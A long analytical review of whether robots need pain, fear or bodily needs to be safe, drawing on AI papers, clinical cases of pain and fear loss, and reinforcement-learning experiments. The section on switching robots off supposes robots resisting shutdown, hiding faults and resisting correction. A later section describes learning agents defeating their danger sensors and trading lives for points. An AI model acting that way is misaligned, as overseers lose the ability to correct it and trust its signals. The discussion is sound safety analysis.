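*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. It proves that, under certain conditions, an agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe once it is capable enough. Under the same conditions, simple or even random behaviour is safe. Maximising empowerment is a fixed objective about outcomes, so it carries the same risk where those conditions hold. The paper's remedy is to limit the agent's capability by the right amount. A robot that needs people because it is weak would fit that remedy, but the protection would then come from its weakness.

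### Internal states for language models

*Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, the most recent of the four papers, is about language models that handle images and video as well as text. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, again including Damasio, posted it as a preprint in 2025, and the journal *Neuron* published it in 2026. They argue that AI research has concentrated on external embodiment, such as moving robot arms, and that safer AI also requires internal embodiment.

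The preprint proposes that a model track internal energy, thermal stress and arousal. A university press release, which Neuroscience News' *AI Body Gap* reprints, mentions uncertainty, processing load and confidence instead. These signals would persist and shape what the system does over time, and they wouldn't have to copy human biology.

A kitchen robot's uncertainty could measure how evenly its estimate is spread over the possibilities. If the robot judges a pan equally likely to be hot or cold, its uncertainty is 1 bit, and if it is 99% sure that the pan is cold, its uncertainty is about 0.08 bits. Processing load is the share of its computing capacity in use, which matters because an overloaded robot may react late. Confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being right. Because these signals persist, a robot that misjudged three pans in the morning could still move cautiously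 in the afternoon.

These variables are not affect merely because they are internal. Like the robot arm's temperature reading, uncertainty takes on valence only when the system acts on it, by slowing down or asking for help. It might then count as functional affect, in the loose sense that covers many control programs. But uncertainty and confidence concern the robot's knowledge, not its upkeep, since a robot in perfect repair can still be unable to tell whether a pan is hot. They therefore fit the weak claim, while energy and thermal stress fit the middle one, and processing load falls somewhere between the two claims.

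Marco Iacoboni, a senior author, argues in the press release that a system without internal costs has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors. But ordinary training can discourage such errors. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and training penalises it by the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Stating 90% gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33, while stating 60% gives 0.24, so training favours the confidence that matches the model's accuracy. This may fail in unfamiliar situations, but a persistent confidence variable could fail there too, because the robot also has to compute it from what it has learned.

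The paper's main illustration is a perception test using point-light displays, which show about a dozen dots at the main joints of a human body, with no outline or face. People readily see a person in the dots. Kadambi and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 mistook such a figure for a constellation. Later versions recognised it, but the models they tried, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still failed when the image was rotated by 20 degrees. *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025) found consistently low scores across a range of models, both for single figures and for interacting pairs. All of these models are now more than a year old.

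The press release attributes human success to a lifetime of bodily experience, but it also notes that newborns, who have had very little, can do the task. The improvement between versions of Gemini also counts against this explanation, because the later versions still had no body or internal needs. Kadambi and colleagues themselves expect more training and better architectures to help. A fairer test of their theory would be to add internal variables to a model and see whether its score rose.

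The test has some relevance to people's safety. A robot that looks after old people must recognise somebody who has fallen, and a fallen person is turned by far more than 20 degrees. But such a robot would normally have a full image and perhaps a depth sensor, and engineers can check directly whether it detects people on the floor. A failure with dots would be a reason to make that check, but it wouldn't show that the robot needed to feel hungry or hot.

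Kadambi and colleagues also propose tests of internal embodiment, though these could reward the wrong behaviour. In one, an agent has to keep its energy and temperature stable by resting or looking for food, even when this conflicts with its task. A robot that put down a pot of boiling oil beside a child to recharge might score well. Another proposed test measures whether an agent helps others in distress, which is closer to what people around a robot would want.

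### Whether such a robot would let people switch it off

A robot that values its own survival may resist being switched off. In the 2025 paper's terms, a robot that is off has no empowerment, because it cannot affect what happens next. If its planner can foresee this, it will prefer plans that keep the robot running, even if the robot has no hatred of people or wish for power. The robot might keep away from whoever carries the remote control, or hide a fault that would lead to a recall. It might also resist correction, since new software could replace the policy it is trying to preserve.

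A robot without any concern for itself can have a milder form of the same problem. If its job is to water the plants, it has some reason to stay on, because it can't water them while it is off. Unlike a need to survive, that reason goes away once the plants are watered.

Christov-Moore and colleagues define a terminal state from the agent's own perspective, so a state can be terminal even if someone else could repair the machine. Designers might try to teach a robot that being off is like being asleep, and a robot that expected to wake up with a full battery and new seals might even welcome it. But that robot would no longer be mortal in the sense their argument requires.

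They concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that an agent powerful enough to reshape the world, but with no intrinsic stake in it, may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share priorities with people. The first claim compares two dangers without measuring either, and people could also choose to build neither kind of agent. The second depends on which priorities people and robots share. Both may want to keep the house from burning down, but when people want to switch the robot off, their priorities conflict with the robot's.

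Man and Damasio rely on empathy to settle such conflicts. But a robot that is hurt by other people's distress could stop the hurt without helping them. It could comfort a crying child, but it could also leave the room or turn off its microphone. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) warns that a robot with a drive to reduce its own pain might try to eliminate the sources of that pain, potentially including the people who came to it for empathy. Similarly, Crable argues that disciplining an AI by threatening to shut it down could simply encourage it to evade detection. A robot that fears for its integrity is the most likely to respond to such a threat.

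A more promising reply is that bounded needs are safer than open-ended goals. For an organism, too much food or heat is as harmful as too little. A designer can express this with a total discomfort *D* = Σ(*xᵢ* − *xᵢ**)², where *xᵢ* is the current level of each need and *xᵢ** is its ideal level. Once every need is at its ideal level, the robot gains nothing by acquiring more. Squaring the differences also discourages the robot from sacrificing one need to another. Being 4 units off on one need adds 16 to *D*, while being 2 units off on each of two needs adds only 8 in total. If one of the needs stood for people's safety, neglecting it to perfect the battery level would add a large amount to *D*.

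This reply works better for the 2019 proposal than for the 2025 one. Homeostasis has a point at which the agent has enough, but an agent that maximises empowerment can always use more options. Christov-Moore and colleagues derive this unbounded goal from a bounded need by asking how the agent can best secure that need for as long as possible. Even a robot that needs only a 70% charge could keep stockpiling batteries or guarding the socket indefinitely to make that charge more certain. To keep its needs satiable, designers would also have to limit how far ahead it plans and how much certainty it seeks. These limits would give the robot less reason to resist being switched off, but they would also remove much of the long-term planning that was supposed to lead to care.

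### Machines that might suffer

Building a robot that really felt pain would raise a moral problem, whether or not the pain made the robot safer. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* calls creating such robots morally fraught, since it might amount to inflicting pain on them, and questions whether the benefit would justify the harm. According to *Artificial consciousness*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on the study of artificial consciousness until 2050, because a conscious machine might be able to suffer. Man and Damasio want to use their machines to investigate consciousness and the process of feeling, and such a moratorium would cover at least part of that work.

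The objection is most awkward for supporters of the strong claim. If danger signals work only when the robot feels them, every safe robot must be capable of something like pain, and each one sold adds to the possible suffering. Supporters of the middle claim can say that their robots regulate themselves without feeling anything. They can't be sure, however, because there is no agreed test for feeling in a machine, and if feeling arises from homeostasis, as one theory holds, their robots are more likely to feel than a thermostat or a chatbot.

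Metzinger and others have also discussed whether a machine could be conscious without suffering, perhaps in something like the meditative states of the Buddhist tradition. To be safe, such a machine would still have to pull its hand off a hot pan. If it could do so calmly, a damage signal would work without suffering, and designers would have no safety reason to build a machine that suffers. Otherwise, a safe machine would have to be able to suffer, and the moral objection to building it would remain.

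### Affect in name only

Moss (2016) argues in *Genes, affect, and reason* that human affect belongs to an evolved biological system of hormones, neurotransmitters and ancient brain structures, and that a machine without genes or a living body can have affect in name only. This challenges the worry about suffering, which assumes that an artificial body could produce genuine affect.

One of Moss's examples is Kismet, a sociable robot for which Cynthia Breazeal and Rodney Brooks designed artificial emotions. Its disgust consisted of signalling that it rejected an unwanted stimulus. Human disgust evolved to keep people from swallowing toxins, and it involves nausea and gagging, but Kismet has no digestive system. If its job were to clear up animal waste, it would have to approach the waste, and calling any part of this "disgust" would be arbitrary. This is a fair criticism of the label but not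 of the robot's safety, since a robot can find and remove waste whatever its response is called.

Moss's other main example concerns people's safety more directly. A robot that minds a playing child might call out, "Stop running, you might get hurt!" A mother also sees that the child enjoys running and benefits from it, so she balances the risk against the fun. Moss argues that a robot with only cognitive rules would have too many possibilities to consider if it tried to do the same, especially with a crowd of children in a playground. This part of the argument is less convincing now. Moss also doubted that a machine could judge whether food that has fallen on the floor is still fit to eat, but language models, which have no hormones, now handle everyday questions of that sort. This does not show that a robot could apply such judgement quickly enough while watching twenty children.

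Moss's biological objection to the argument from mortality is stronger than his scepticism about labels. He points out that survival is only part of what drives organisms, and that most human social emotions concern reproduction, including courtship, status and the rearing of children. Female salmon exhaust themselves to the point of death to spawn, and some male spiders offer themselves to the female as food. Both behaviours serve the animal's offspring while destroying its own body. Parents who run into a burning house for a child also risk their own lives. If care in animals evolved largely from looking after offspring, a robot that has learned only to preserve itself lacks the part of biology most relevant to protecting a child.

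## Evidence from people who lack pain, fear or gut feelings

In *R.U.R.*, a robot without pain nerves breaks a finger and doesn't mind. A few people are born unable to feel pain, and others have lost pain, fear or gut feelings through disease or brain damage. Most of the harm that doctors describe falls on the patients themselves, so the evidence is mainly about an agent's own safety and much less about the safety of anyone nearby.

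### People born without pain

*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) first describes a ten-year-old street performer who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off the roof of a house. The researchers then studied six children from three families in northern Pakistan, none of whom had ever felt pain in any part of the body. All six had bitten and injured their lips or tongue in their first four years, and two had lost a third of the tongue. Most had also had fractures or bone infections, which adults discovered only later, when the child limped or stopped using a limb.

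The children's other senses worked. They could feel touch, pressure and tickling, and could tell hot food from cold. Their intelligence was normal, and the older ones had learned which events are supposed to hurt, so they acted as if in pain after a football tackle.

Each family had a different mutation in the gene SCN9A, which encodes a channel that lets sodium into nerve cells and helps them fire. Cox and colleagues put the normal and mutated genes into laboratory cells and measured the electric current through the channels. The current peaked at about 373 picoamps per unit of cell size with the normal gene, and at 5 or 6 with the mutated versions, which was no different from cells without the gene. Since the loss of a single channel can remove pain and leave the neighbouring senses almost intact, pain in humans is not just very strong touch or heat.

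GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* estimates that the condition affects about one person in a million. Almost all adults with it develop joint destruction, most often in the ankles, hips and lower back. *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy* describes a 42-year-old man who had often burned his fingers on his cigarettes. By his thirties, fractures he hadn't felt and many tiny injuries had left several joints swollen, unstable and deformed. A person with the condition can learn not to touch a stove, but can't prevent this kind of joint damage by avoiding any single event. The damage builds up because no pain prompts the person to limp, shift weight or rest.

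The records of early deaths are harder to interpret. According to *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis*, older studies found that nearly 20% of affected children died before the age of three, though outcomes have since improved. Patients with this form of the condition also can't sweat, and overheating can kill them. *Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* reports recurrent fever in 89% of 181 such patients and intellectual disability in 75%, so the lack of pain is only one of several possible causes of death. Cox and colleagues heard of no increase in early deaths in the families they studied. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* lists accumulated injuries among the reasons that affected children live shorter lives, but gives no separate figure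 for their effect.

Reasoning can replace some of what pain does. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers as a baby but had stopped by age five because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. Women with the condition tend to live cautiously, while boys and men more often take risks that kill them. Since neither group feels pain, its absence can't fully explain why the boys and men are more reckless.

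Caution doesn't fully protect people who can't feel pain, however. In *The Gift Nobody Wants*, Brand and Yancey (1993) recount what Brand, a surgeon, heard about Jane, a student in Canada whose neurologist described her as a careful "prize patient". Her car slid into a ditch, and she tried to lift one of its wheels. She heard a crack, felt nothing and drove to the hospital, where an X-ray showed a broken spine. A few weeks later she felt hot in her plaster cast and tore it off, so the bone healed badly and eventually cut her spinal cord. She died soon after turning twenty, from a urinary infection she hadn't noticed in time.

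Jane knew that she was fragile, but on most of these occasions she lacked information about her own body, which a robot can get from a strain gauge or a thermometer. Congenital insensitivity to pain removes both the detection of damage and its unpleasantness. It therefore supports the weak claim, at least for the patient's own safety, but we can't tell from it whether danger signals have to hurt.

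### Sensing damage without minding it

People with pain asymbolia detect damage but don't pull away from it. They can report that a pinprick is painful and where it is, but some smile during the test or offer the other hand. The condition usually follows injury to the insula, a part of the cortex folded inside the side of the brain. The neurologists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described it in the 1920s. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* includes these patients among people who maim and kill themselves. But only a few dozen cases are on record, mostly seen in hospital after a stroke or head injury, so nobody has a reliable rate of injury.

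People born without pain get no pain signal when a hand is burning, so they also lack the urge to move it that pain would cause. People with pain asymbolia get the signal but don't react to it. If the information alone were enough to make them act, they would move the hand, just as a driver stops at a red light. A robot arm that measures a pan at 200 °C and keeps gripping it likewise has the information but doesn't act on it.

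Other cases nearly separate the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett on patients who receive morphine after a pain has begun. They often report that the pain is as intense as before but that they no longer mind it, as do some people who have had a lobotomy. The essay also describes the reverse case, a German man whose stroke had damaged the brain areas that register bodily sensation. When researchers applied enough heat to one spot on his arm, he became agitated and called the feeling clearly unpleasant, but he couldn't say where it was and rejected words such as "burning" and "slight pain".

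Philosophers disagree about what people with pain asymbolia lack. Nikola Grahek held that they have the sensation of pain without its unpleasantness. Colin Klein argued in 2015 that the pain itself is intact and that they have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. His main evidence is that many of them also ignore threats that don't hurt, such as a raised fist or a shouted warning. If Klein is right, a damage signal motivates a creature only if it already cares about its body. This is about as close as the human evidence comes to supporting the middle claim.

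A robot arm with a simple cut-out, however, would let go of the pan whether or not it cared about its fingertips. Asymbolia raises a different problem for the strong claim. Patients say they feel pain, but it doesn't protect them, so defenders of the claim have to specify that the unpleasantness must be felt, not just the pain.

### Brand's artificial pain system

Brand spent years treating leprosy, which destroys nerves in the cooler parts of the body. He concluded that patients lost fingers and toes mostly through injuries they didn't notice, not because the disease rotted their flesh. At the leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana, he tried to give them a substitute for pain. His plan, modelled on the nervous system, was to use sensors at the hand or foot, wiring to carry the signal, and a device to alert the patient.

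Engineers at Louisiana State University made metal discs smaller than a shirt button, whose electrical resistance changed under pressure, and fitted several of them into a glove and a sock. The team then had to set a pressure limit that would distinguish gripping a fork from gripping broken glass and allow for the extra force on a foot stepping off a kerb. The most serious damage in these patients also came from ordinary forces repeated thousands of times, which no single threshold would catch. A healthy finger adapts to this repeated stress, since inflammation can make it ten times more sensitive while it heals. The team settled for fixed limits on pressure and temperature.

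The sensors cost about $450 each and wore out or corroded after a few hundred uses, so a patient could ruin a $2,000 sock on a long walk. Short circuits set off false alarms. Patients began to worry more about protecting the sensors than about protecting themselves.

The engineers had hoped to keep "the good parts of pain without the bad". Their first warning device, which resembled a hearing aid, hummed under normal pressure, buzzed when the danger was slight and made a piercing noise when it was real. A patient with a damaged hand would turn a screwdriver too hard, hear the noise, assume it was another false alarm and carry on. Blinking lights worked no better. One of the engineers, Professor Tims, told Brand that they would never protect these limbs "unless the signal really hurts".

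A student then built a coil that gave a harmless but painful electric shock. Because the patients' hands had no feeling, the team taped the coil to the armpit, a warm place that leprosy usually spares. Some volunteers dropped out. Those who stayed tended to resent the shocks as punishment for breaking rules. Brand thought this was because a shock in the armpit had no natural connection with a hand in danger.

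One of the most conscientious volunteers, Charles, ended Brand's hopes for the project. He was trying to loosen a rusted bolt on a motorcycle engine when the coil shocked him and he jerked back. He then disconnected a wire, forced the bolt loose with a wrench, and reconnected the wire. After five years and more than a million dollars, the team gave up. "Any system that allowed our patients freedom of choice was doomed," Brand concluded. He thought natural pain works because it is unpleasant, it lasts as long as the danger does, and the person can't switch it off.

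This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a neutral warning is enough, and for these patients it wasn't. It is not a strong test, because Brand and Yancey give no count of patients or injuries, describe no comparison group, and published their account in a memoir about twenty years later. The false alarms are also a serious confounder. People learn to ignore an alarm that is often wrong, so a reliable buzzer might have worked better.

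The shock hurt, but Charles still got round it. Brand offers two explanations, that the pain was in the wrong place and that the switch was within reach. The project never tested them separately, but the second is enough to explain what Charles did. He could always choose between the shock and the trouble of disconnecting the wire, so the system could deter him only as much as the one he minded less. Unplugging a wire takes a few seconds, so a stronger shock would have made no difference.

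Natural pain also fails to protect the body when someone blocks it. Brand and Yancey describe the basketball player Bob Gross, whose team doctor injected a strong painkiller into three places in his injured ankle before a game. A bone in the ankle broke with a snap audible across the arena, and Gross ran up and down the court twice more before he fell.

### A machine built to obey the warning

Brand's system failed at the step where a person had to choose to act on its signals. A robot doesn't need that step. If an engineer wires the pressure sensor to the brakes, the robot stops whether or not it finds the signal unpleasant. Brand's main lesson therefore doesn't apply to a robot of this kind.

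It applies much better to a robot that learns or plans. If the planner treats the warning as one penalty to weigh against finishing the task, and the robot's actions can affect the sensor, the robot may find a way to prevent the warning without avoiding the harm, as unplugging the wire does. An arm that loses points whenever its fingertips get hot could learn to carry pans on the back of its hand, where it has no sensors. It could learn this without any wish to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

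*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* draws a similar lesson from Brand's project. It treats pain as a slow but trustworthy check on a fast learner whose plans are often wrong. A person crossing hot sand to reach water may have misjudged the distance, or the water may not be there, but pain still signals the harm to their feet. This check works only if the agent cannot remove the signal, though the essay allows that a good enough reason can outweigh it, as when someone saws off a trapped hand to survive.

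In the example of the robot arm holding hot oil above a child, the right action was to accept the damage and keep hold of the pan. A planner should therefore be able to outweigh some danger signals but never disconnect them. A separate stop that the planner can't control should handle the cases where no trade-off is acceptable. This is an argument for the separation that safety engineers already practise, and against Pessoa's fully integrated design.

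The signal in a learning machine probably does not have to be unpleasant in any further sense. The essay reproduces an argument by Brian Tomasik about an agent that collects rewards *r* over a fixed number of steps *T*. Adding a constant *c* to every reward changes the total from Σ*r* to Σ*r* + *cT*. Since *cT* is the same for every plan, the best plan stays the best, even if *c* is large enough to make every punishment a positive number. The robot's safety depends on the size of the gap between the rewards for safe and harmful outcomes. The sign does matter if the agent can end the task early, because losing points at every step gives it a reason to quit and gaining them gives it a reason to continue.

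Robots face the same problem Brand had with thresholds. Robot skins that detect damage are far better hardware than his discs, but somebody still has to decide how much force is too much for a given object, finger and amount of earlier wear. A robot should use a cracked fingertip more gently, as people do with an inflamed finger. A designer can program that, and nothing in Brand's experience suggests that the robot would have to feel sore.

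### Patient S.M.

S.M. has a rare genetic condition, Urbach–Wiethe disease, that has destroyed both of her amygdalae, the small structures deep in the brain that help to link a stimulus with danger. In a 1995 experiment, Antoine Bechara and colleagues showed her coloured slides, some of which came just before a very loud horn. She could say afterwards which colour went with the horn, but unlike other people, she never began to sweat in anticipation of it.

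In a 2011 study, Justin Feinstein and colleagues tried to frighten S.M., a woman with damage to both amygdalae. They took her to an exotic pet shop, although she had always said she hated snakes. She held one for about three minutes, said how interesting it was, and asked fifteen times whether she could touch the larger and more dangerous ones. In a haunted house, she walked ahead of the group and startled one of the actors by poking him in the head. Scary films didn't frighten her either, though other films made her feel disgust, sadness and happiness.

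Her own history is more relevant to safety. A man in a park once held a knife to her throat. She calmly talked her way out, walked home, and walked through the same park the next day. She has also been held up at gunpoint and has nearly died in an incident of domestic violence. Feinstein and colleagues attribute much of this to her difficulty in detecting and avoiding danger. But she has lived in a dangerous neighbourhood, so it is uncertain how much her lack of fear contributed, and her calm may have helped her with the man in the park.

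People without an amygdala can still panic, although for some years they seemed unable to feel fear at all. In 2013 Feinstein's group asked S.M. and two other patients with the same damage to take a breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which is harmless but produces a sensation of suffocating. All three had panic attacks, compared with three of twelve healthy volunteers. *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* notes that such patients can also have spontaneous attacks, and suggests that an intact amygdala may help to suppress panic. *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* interprets the result as a sign that other brain regions can produce the response to carbon dioxide, and mentions the hypothalamus and parts of the brainstem.

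So S.M. has a strong alarm about suffocation, a threat inside the body, but very little caution about threats she can see, such as knives and snakes. This bears on the middle claim, because its defenders expect a robot that monitors its own condition to become cautious about the outside world. They can fairly answer that the amygdala normally connects internal alarms to outward caution, and that a robot would need an equivalent. But then the robot's safety would depend on that connection, which an engineer could attach to any alarm, including one that did not come from the robot's own needs.

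### The somatic marker hypothesis and the Iowa gambling task

Damasio's proposal for feeling machines grew out of work with another group of patients, who have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. Many keep normal memory and intelligence but make ruinous choices about money, work and other people. They also show little emotion when others would expect it.

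According to the somatic marker hypothesis, the bad choices result from the missing emotion. When an action turns out badly, the body reacts, for example with sweating or a racing heart, and the brain stores that reaction with the situation. When a similar option comes up again, the brain revives the reaction, which steers the person away before any careful reasoning. The brain can do this by producing the bodily change and sensing it, or by simulating the change without involving the body, which Damasio calls the "as-if" loop. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls objects that routing a decision through the sweat glands and sensing the result would be slow and noisy, and that the brain could instead use the option's stored value directly.

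Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced the Iowa gambling task in 1994 to test the hypothesis. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how many cards there will be or what the decks contain. The player wins money on every card and also loses money on some.

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Result over ten cards |
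|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

A player who drew only from decks A and B would lose $2,500 overall, while one who drew only from C and D would gain $2,500. Most healthy players drift towards C and D, but patients with ventromedial damage tend to keep choosing A and B.

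In the 1997 study that made the task famous, the group measured how much ten healthy players and six patients sweated as they played. They stopped the game after twenty cards, and then every ten cards, to ask what the players thought was happening. After about ten cards, once they had met some losses, the healthy players began to sweat more before taking a card from A or B, although they couldn't yet say that anything was wrong with those decks. By about the fiftieth card they reported a hunch, and by about the eightieth card, seven of the ten could explain the game. The other three never could, but they chose well anyway. The patients never sweated in anticipation. Three of the six worked out which decks were bad but still chose from them.

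Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the first part of this in 2004. They suspected open questions had failed to reveal much of what the players knew, so they asked twenty healthy players to rate each deck, estimate what it would pay and say which they would choose. By these measures, players usually knew enough to prefer the good decks by the time they started choosing them, and often earlier. If so, the game is no evidence that an unconscious bodily signal was guiding them. The sweating could just as easily have resulted from what they already knew.

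Their questionnaire doesn't explain why the three patients who knew which decks were bad chose them anyway. Maia and McClelland suggested that such patients may have trouble giving up a preference. The order of the cards makes this plausible, because the only loss in the first ten cards of deck B is on the ninth. After eight cards, B has paid $800 and D only $400, so attentive players will prefer B at first and must later change their minds. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this in 2005 by rearranging the cards so that the losses in the bad decks appeared early. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy players.

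*Sweating the Small Stuff*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Boban Simonovic and colleagues, found that players with stronger anticipatory sweating did somewhat better on the task. This fits the somatic marker hypothesis, but it could also be that players who understand the decks better both choose better and get more nervous about the bad ones.

A machine could win this game easily. A program that tried ten cards from each deck and kept a running average would get −$25 a card for A and B and +$25 for C and D, then take every remaining card from C or D. These averages could be called valence, since they mark the decks as good or bad and guide the choice, but computing them requires no body or sweat response. The patients' difficulty therefore reflects how human brains arrive at such values. Because the task also involves no physical danger, it is at best indirect evidence about a robot in a kitchen.

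### Sloman's objection

Sloman accepts that damage to the frontal lobes can impair both emotion and decisions, but he denies that this shows decisions need emotion. The damaged tissue might contain mechanisms that both depend on, such as those that direct attention, compare goals and interrupt one line of thought for another. Similarly, a flat battery silences a car's horn and stops the engine from starting, but the engine doesn't need the horn to start. This fits Sloman's wider view that emotions are side effects.

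In the best-known case in this field, an iron bar passed through the head of the railway foreman Phineas Gage in 1848. Accounts of his changed personality have been used ever since as evidence that emotion and judgement are linked. *Understanding Emotions* reports that a reconstruction of the injury puts the worst damage in the left ventromedial cortex, but it also cites recent work suggesting that the bar destroyed connections across the frontal lobe and towards the amygdala. Damage that widespread could have impaired his emotions and his decisions separately, so the objection is hard to rule out.

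A supporter of Damasio can answer that many patients with smaller injuries in roughly the same place also have flat emotions and make poor choices. That makes coincidence unlikely, but it doesn't rule out Sloman's suggestion that one region could support both emotion and decision-making. A better answer would be a case in which a person lost only emotion. The SCN9A mutations come closest, since they disable one kind of sodium channel and leave the brain apparently normal, so Sloman's objection is weak against the conclusion that pain protects human bodies. It is strongest against the gambling task, where the claim about emotion is most ambitious and the damage is least specific.

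### From patients to machines

All these patients have bodies that evolved to depend on what they have lost. Soreness is a human foot's only wear indicator, so a person who stops feeling it has nothing else to go by. A robot can have several independent indicators and a maintenance schedule. Even in people, scheduled inspections can prevent a surprising amount of harm. Many people with diabetes lose the feeling in their feet and walk on open sores. Brand and Yancey report that John Davidson, who ran a diabetes clinic in Atlanta with more than ten thousand patients, learned that 150 of them had undergone amputations in one year, mostly without the clinic's knowledge. He hired a foot specialist and made every patient take off their shoes and socks at each visit, and the amputation rate soon fell by half, although the patients' feet had not regained any feeling.

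Partial sensation also helped a leprosy patient called Pedro, who had one sensitive spot, about the size of a nickel, on his left palm. He led with that part of his hand when he reached for things and used it to test the heat of a coffee cup before picking it up. The hand stayed free of injury for fifteen years. The spot could feel pain, so his case doesn't show that pain is unnecessary, but it suggests that where an agent puts its sensors and how it uses them can matter as much as how many it has.

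The human cases are most useful for identifying functions that a robot needs. Pain alerts a person to slow damage as well as sudden damage, makes an injured part more sensitive until it heals, and is hard to switch off. A robot without equivalents will probably break in ways that resemble the patients' injuries. The cases can't show that only affect could serve these functions, because nobody has been able to give a patient a reliable substitute that acts on the body directly.

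These cases also provide little evidence about the safety of other people. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* compares people with psychopathy and people with damaged amygdalae, and finds matching deficits. Both groups startle less when threatened, sweat less before something unpleasant, learn fear poorly and have trouble recognising fear in a face. S.M. has these deficits, yet the researchers who know her describe her as friendly and outgoing. She does stand unusually close to people. In a 2009 study by Daniel Kennedy and colleagues, she preferred to stand about 34 cm from an experimenter, compared with an average of 76 cm for other participants. Her case suggests that a lack of fear can't fully explain why some people with psychopathy are dangerous, so the shared deficits don't show that an agent without fear would endanger others.

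Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found in 2005 that S.M. failed to recognise fearful faces largely because she didn't look at the eyes, where much of the expression is. When they told her to look there, she recognised fear as well as other people do, but the improvement didn't last and they had to repeat the instruction each time. A programmer could instruct a robot just once to look for the eyes in every face, but the robot would still need a reason or a rule to stop what it was doing when it found that somebody was afraid.

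## Experiments with simulated agents that have fear or bodily needs

Nobody has been able to replace a person's pain with a reliable alarm, but researchers can make the equivalent change to a simulated agent by editing a small part of its program. If an agent with fear crashes less often than one with no protection, that supports only the weak claim that safe action needs danger signals, which few engineers doubt. Only a comparison with agents that use ordinary safety methods could show that fear or bodily need adds something.

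### Reward as relief from a need

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer decides what earns points. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed in papers of 2011 and 2014, calculates the reward from the agent's internal condition instead. Each internal variable, such as energy or temperature, has a set point. The drive *D* is the distance of all the variables from their set points, and the reward is the amount by which the drive falls in one step:

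*r* = β(*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁)

Here β is a positive constant that sets the scale.

Suppose a robot's battery is 40 units below its set point and its motor heat is 30 units above, on scales that make one unit of each equally bad. The drive is √(40² + 30²), or 50. A fast charge that adds 10 units of battery and 10 of heat changes the gaps to 30 and 40, which leaves the drive at 50, so with β at 1 the reward is zero. A slow charge that adds 10 units of battery without heating the motors lowers the drive to about 42.4 and gives a reward of 7.6. Cooling the motors by 10 units instead would give only 5.3, because the battery is further from its set point. The robot therefore tends to deal with its worst need first, without an explicit rule to do so.

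Simply awarding points for charging would have rewarded the fast charge too. It might also have led the robot to run its battery down to earn more points by recharging. Under the homeostatic rule, the robot doesn't benefit from this, because it loses as many points draining the battery as it earns refilling it, and the loss comes first.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) adds that such an agent has a vulnerable body, meaning that its internal condition affects its ability to maintain that condition. A robot with a low battery, for example, may be too slow to reach the charger. This is the middle claim in simulated form, since the danger signal comes from the agent's need to keep itself going. But the drive concerns only the agent's own condition, so scalding a child would not trigger a danger signal in the robot.

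### Fear as a learned penalty

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) kept the designer's rewards but subtracted a penalty for danger, to stop agents from forgetting their worst mistakes. A common type of agent, the deep Q-network, uses a neural network to estimate the long-run value of each action and trains it on stored experiences. Once the agent has learned to avoid a disaster, the store fills with safe experiences and the network gradually forgets what it learned about the disaster. A self-driving car trained this way might have to hit pedestrians periodically to retain what it had learned about avoiding them.

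Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simple game. A player on a hill moves left or right at each turn, sometimes slips at random, and earns more the higher it stands. If it goes over the edge at the top, it dies. The right policy is to climb to a certain point and then step back. A standard agent learned this quickly, but as training continued it drifted into always climbing and kept dying.

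Their remedy is a second network that predicts death. Each time the agent dies, the program labels the last few states before the death as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. Because deaths are rare, it can keep every dangerous state. The second network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states to estimate the probability *F* that a state leads to death within that many steps. When the agent updates its estimate of an action's value, it subtracts λ*F* for the state the action leads to, where λ is the "fear factor". In the hill game λ was 40, so a 50% chance of imminent death subtracted 20 points, while a single step could earn at most 1.

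All the agents with this penalty stopped dying within 14 runs of the hill game. They also did far better at balancing a pole on a cart. In three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, the penalty raised scores. It also reduced deaths in Asteroids, but in Seaquest the agents died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suspect that these agents had learned to exchange lives for points.

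The warning also has to come early enough. On the pole task, agents sometimes failed when the second network learned from only the last few moves before a fall, because by then the pole could no longer be balanced. Extending the window to 20 moves produced milder, earlier warnings, which gave the agents time to correct themselves. For a robot carrying boiling water towards a running child, the length of that window could determine whether it brakes in time.

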